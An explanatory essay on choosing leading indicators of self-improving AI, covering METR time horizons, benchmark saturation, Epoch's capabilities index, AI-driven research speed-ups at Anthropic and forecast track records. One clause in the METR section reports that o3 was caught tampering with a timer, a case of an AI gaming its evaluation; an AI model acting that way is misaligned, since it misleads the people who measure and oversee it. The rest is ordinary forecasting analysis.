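Like the National Science and Technology Council's list, the map has no threshold for deciding when a canary has fallen. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that others develop benchmarks for this. Without a threshold, people can miss a canary that has already fallen. In an example about chatbots that manipulate voters, they mention sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) as a possible canary, though OpenAI's sentiment neuron had already done this well on movie reviews in 2017.

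They also prefer to treat too many milestones as canaries rather than too few, because monitoring a useless one does less harm than missing an important one. This makes sense for choosing what to monitor, but it is a poor rule for judging how close advanced AI is, because a longer list will include more signs that would have appeared anyway. They also acknowledge that a canary may fall too late to leave time for preparation, and that a good map of the remaining obstacles may help researchers overcome them sooner.

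The main advantage of the method is that people using it check whether other abilities depend on a milestone. In 2016 that check would have favored transfer learning, which could help with almost any task, over driving, which few other abilities depend on. The method might also partly serve as a fire alarm. Grace suggests that an alarm helps people partly because it doesn't rely on their own judgment, so they can act cautiously and defend the decision afterwards. A canary that experts had agreed on beforehand could let people do the same, even if it didn't convince everyone.

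### The limits of learning from one history

Yudkowsky remarked in 2017 that people could work out what a victory at Go means if they had watched a thousand Earths go through similar events. They have watched only one, and because general-purpose models arrived on it, all the achievements that made people expect them sooner seem to have pointed the right way and all the delays the wrong way, however good or bad the reasoning was. If AI had stalled in 2018, AlphaGo would now look like a false alarm. Calculating a likelihood ratio for any of these signs requires knowing how often it would have appeared if advanced AI had still been far off, which nobody can check. Deep Blue's chess victory, which came when advanced AI was still far off, gives some idea, but it is only one case.

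The table also overstates the number of independent cases. Pretrained image networks, transfer learning and the language tests of 2019 were all stages in the spread of pretraining. They therefore count as one big success, not three, for the idea that good signs come from one method working on very different tasks. With six explanations and about ten signs, at least one explanation was likely to fit reasonably well by chance.

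Hindsight makes past uncertainty look foolish. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson describes how critics ridiculed him for saying on a 2009 podcast that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI but was radically uncertain how long it would take. That was a sensible answer three years before AlexNet. Hindsight also affects the likelihood ratios in the table, because anyone estimating them in 2026 knows which methods succeeded. The council's list and the 2016 survey give some protection against this, since they were written before the outcome was known. But the council named transfer learning without mentioning text prediction, and it is much easier to pick out the right papers now.

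Famous achievements also attracted money and talent, which makes it harder to tell why their methods carried over to later models. Today's models may resemble the image-recognition networks partly because so many researchers copied AlexNet after its win. But money and attention alone were not enough. Car makers spent heavily on self-driving technology, which contributed very little to general-purpose models.

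## Choosing leading indicators today

Ranking the signs of 2014 to 2017 is fairly easy now that we know which methods won. People watching AI in late 2026 don't have that hindsight. General-purpose models have arrived, and many watchers now worry about AI that can do AI research with little human help. Such AI could build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and progress might then be too fast for people to steer.

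The older cases suggest three questions about any measure proposed as an early sign of self-improving AI. The first is whether the measure would look much the same if such AI were decades away. The second is whether it covers different kinds of work or one kind many times over. The third is how much of a rise comes from spending more on computing, as with the Atari scores.

### METR's time horizons

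The best-known measure comes from METR, the nonprofit that caught o3 tampering with a timer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has an AI model try each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

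Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, which is its *50% time horizon*. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 80% reliability, the model's horizon was only a little over one hour.

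The estimate is so loose because METR has few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those. Researchers estimated the times for the rest. In a later review of its method, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the Opus 4.6 horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The model's 50% horizon would even have fallen, to 9 hours, if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

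The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even a steady doubling of time horizons may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

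In November METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks lack clear scores, which Karpathy listed among the conveniences of Go.

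Another data point that fits a well-known trend should hardly change anyone's mind, since people who expect self-improving AI soon and people who don't already know about the trend. A clear break in the trend or rapid gains on the judgment tasks would be more informative.

### How far a small error moves the date

To see what the trend can and can't predict, take the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 and ask when it will reach 192 hours, nearly five working weeks. The calculation is

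days needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

and since 192 is 12 × 16, the horizon has to double four times. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. The longer-run figure of about 210 days comes from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Doubling time | Days for four doublings | Horizon reaches 192 hours |
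|---|---|---|
| 104 days | 416 | March 2027 |
| 129 days | 516 | July 2027 |
| 158 days | 632 | October 2027 |
| 210 days | 840 | May 2028 |

Each day of error in the doubling time moves the date by one day per doubling, so an error of 10%, or 13 days, moves this date by about seven weeks. Reaching a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes 7.4 doublings, which widens the gap between the forecasts based on 104-day and 158-day doubling times from seven months to thirteen.

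The starting point matters even more here. If the true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, a 129-day doubling time brings it to 192 hours in December 2027. If it was 66 hours, the horizon passed 192 hours in August 2026. Both dates assume that the trend continues, and the confidence interval doesn't cover the possibility that it won't.

Cotra, who works at METR, ran into this problem with a forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Some of that jump may have been noise, since the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is close to the previous record. And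 because the old task set is unreliable above 16 hours, it can't be used to tell whether 24 was a good guess.

### Benchmarks and the index that combines them

SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark becomes less useful over time. It has 500 real software problems from public Python projects, and for a while AI companies listed its score first when they announced a new model. The best score rose from about 72% at the end of 2024 to 81% a year later. In its review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the slow final gains puzzling because it estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed, and different models had together solved 87%.

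In February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw raises scores and the second lowers them, so changes of a few points near the end were hard to interpret. Someone who relied on the benchmark in 2025 might have concluded that AI coding was slowing down, even though METR's time horizons were growing faster than before.

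FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, is also nearing its maximum score. The best score was 2% when forecasters began making predictions for 2025, and about 41% by the end of that year. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). With 6% left, the test can't show whether AI progress in mathematics is still speeding up.

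Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a harder new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old benchmark becomes too easy to distinguish between models. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

By early August 2026 the highest score was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide, equal to over five months of progress at the recent rate, so the index is better for comparing years than for ranking this month's models.

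The index is good at showing which of two models is more capable, but nobody knows how much practical difference a point makes. A rise from 150 to 155 could mean that a model is slightly better at homework or that it can now run a laboratory. The index also leaves out whatever its benchmarks don't measure, as the Atari median did.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data and staff. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, a small team reviewed performance data, computing records, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about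 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate of 2 varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

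1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If the growth in compute hasn't changed, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(work × computing). With the same computing, going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
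3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the work has to keep growing. That brings the figure to perhaps 10.

The second step depends heavily on its assumption. If researchers' work accounted for 70% of discovery rather than half, the range would be about 3 to 5 instead of 4 to 9. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which seems to support the estimate, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and criticized its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also noted that people are bad at judging such speed-ups.

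Even so, this is the best of the current measures. It is close to the outcome people care about, and it would be less likely to rise if machines couldn't do AI research. It also surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems fair for someone outside the company, who can't see most of the evidence. But like Etzioni's canaries, the measure may rise too late to leave much time to act.

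Mowshowitz says the result fits what OpenAI has reported about its own progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also released the company's *pretraining loss* since GPT-3.5, which shows how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. He suggested that labs agree on limits for such measures and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

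In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic with the company's own curve. Baidu's 2017 power law described loss, and researchers can still use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But as Kaplan points out, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so someone who followed only loss would have missed much of what changed after o1.

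### Training compute and revenue

Training compute, which OpenAI's 2018 chart made look like the obvious thing to track, is now much harder to measure and probably less informative. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that Anthropic wrote "most", so the largest Claude models may well have used more.

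In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no company across the whole industry had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They were very unsure. If they were right, the largest training runs barely grew in a year when models improved quickly, and anyone judging progress by the size of the largest run would have wrongly concluded that it had stalled. As backslashN notes, this is also bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

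Revenue is easier to observe. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and Todd puts it at $100 billion by July 2026.

Revenue, like the number of robotaxi rides, depends on more than what the software can do. A company can also earn a lot from software that writes routine code and produces no original ideas. Revenue is still worth watching because it pays for more research, but it is better evidence of how much labs can spend next year than of how close they are to self-improving AI.

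### How recent forecasts did

In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
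| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, as Brundage's one-year Atari forecasts had been. More tellingly, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, two researchers whose AGI forecasts differ by decades. They differ largely because they disagree about what high benchmark scores mean, so a score they both expect can't show which of them is right.

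Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts found that nearly everyone, including Todd, underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models had passed that by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Todd also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86. The median AI researcher in a late 2024 survey expected such a solution in about 2054.

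Todd blames two mistakes. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

*AI 2027* seems to have predicted faster progress than has occurred. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, its authors found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%.

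Todd's review and the AI 2027 team's 65% figure can both be right because they compare progress with different forecasts. If AI 2027 predicted that a score would rise by 40 points in a year, a typical forecaster predicted 20, and it rose by 28, progress would be at 70% of the AI 2027 pace and 140% of the typical forecaster's. The 65% figure also covers only 2025, while Todd's review includes the mathematics results of 2026. And AI 2027 described the course of events that the team considered the single most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

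The percentage also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66% when they averaged by type of prediction, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%. At 65% of the pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Slower growth in computing and staff would shift that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both periods are close enough to 2026 that the slower pace gives little reassurance.

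### The evidence the public can't see

In 2016, White House officials warned that progress towards general AI would be harder to monitor if researchers worked in secret. This has largely happened. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump. The acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included.

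Much of METR's evidence is also hidden from readers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so readers have to decide how far they trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access to their models and free use of them.

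The gap between a company's public and private assessments can matter when an indicator is near a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the speed-up was already above 2, and that METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold.

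More disclosure would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first is the most useful for foreseeing self-improvement. Until outsiders can check such figures, a flat public trend is weak evidence that AI has slowed down, because a lab may not have released its best models.

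### A procedure for picking indicators

Mapping which abilities depend on which, as Cremer and Whittlestone proposed, can suggest what to watch. The next job is to decide how to read it, before the results come in:

1. Name the outcome and give it a deadline.
2. Write down how likely each possible result is if the outcome is coming and if it isn't, and how far each result would move the estimate.
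3. Include a measure that could show slowing. A worn-out benchmark can't, but a test that AI still does badly on can. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes one from July, a complex board game that tests whether models learn from experience.
4. Fix the wording, including who judges, which models count and how much computing they may use.
5. Set a date to review the forecast.

METR's judgment tasks make a good example. Suppose an observer gives a 25% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will choose most of the research projects at at least one leading lab. The observer picks two measures to check on June 30, 2027. The first is whether METR's staff find at least one in ten AI-designed tests useful when they don't know who wrote each test. The second is whether the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by less than 7 points in a year, half the recent rate. The probabilities below are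 invented, and any other observer's would be too.

| Result by June 30, 2027 | Chance if the outcome is coming | Chance if it isn't | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten AI-designed tests useful | 70% | 35% | 40% |
| Fewer than one in ten useful | 30% | 65% | 13% |
| Index rises by less than 7 points | 10% | 25% | 12% |
| Index rises by 7 points or more | 90% | 75% | 29% |

The test-design task can change the estimate a lot in either direction, while a normal year for the index hardly changes it. Each row starts separately from 25%. The two measures overlap, so the observer shouldn't simply multiply their effects.

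The first measure should count only designs that no person has edited and should set a fixed limit on computing. Otherwise, a lab could pass by generating thousands of designs and having staff pick the best. The second should count only if an evaluator with inside access confirms that progress in the labs' unreleased models has slowed too. If nobody can confirm that, or METR doesn't repeat its test, the observer should not use that measure to change the estimate.
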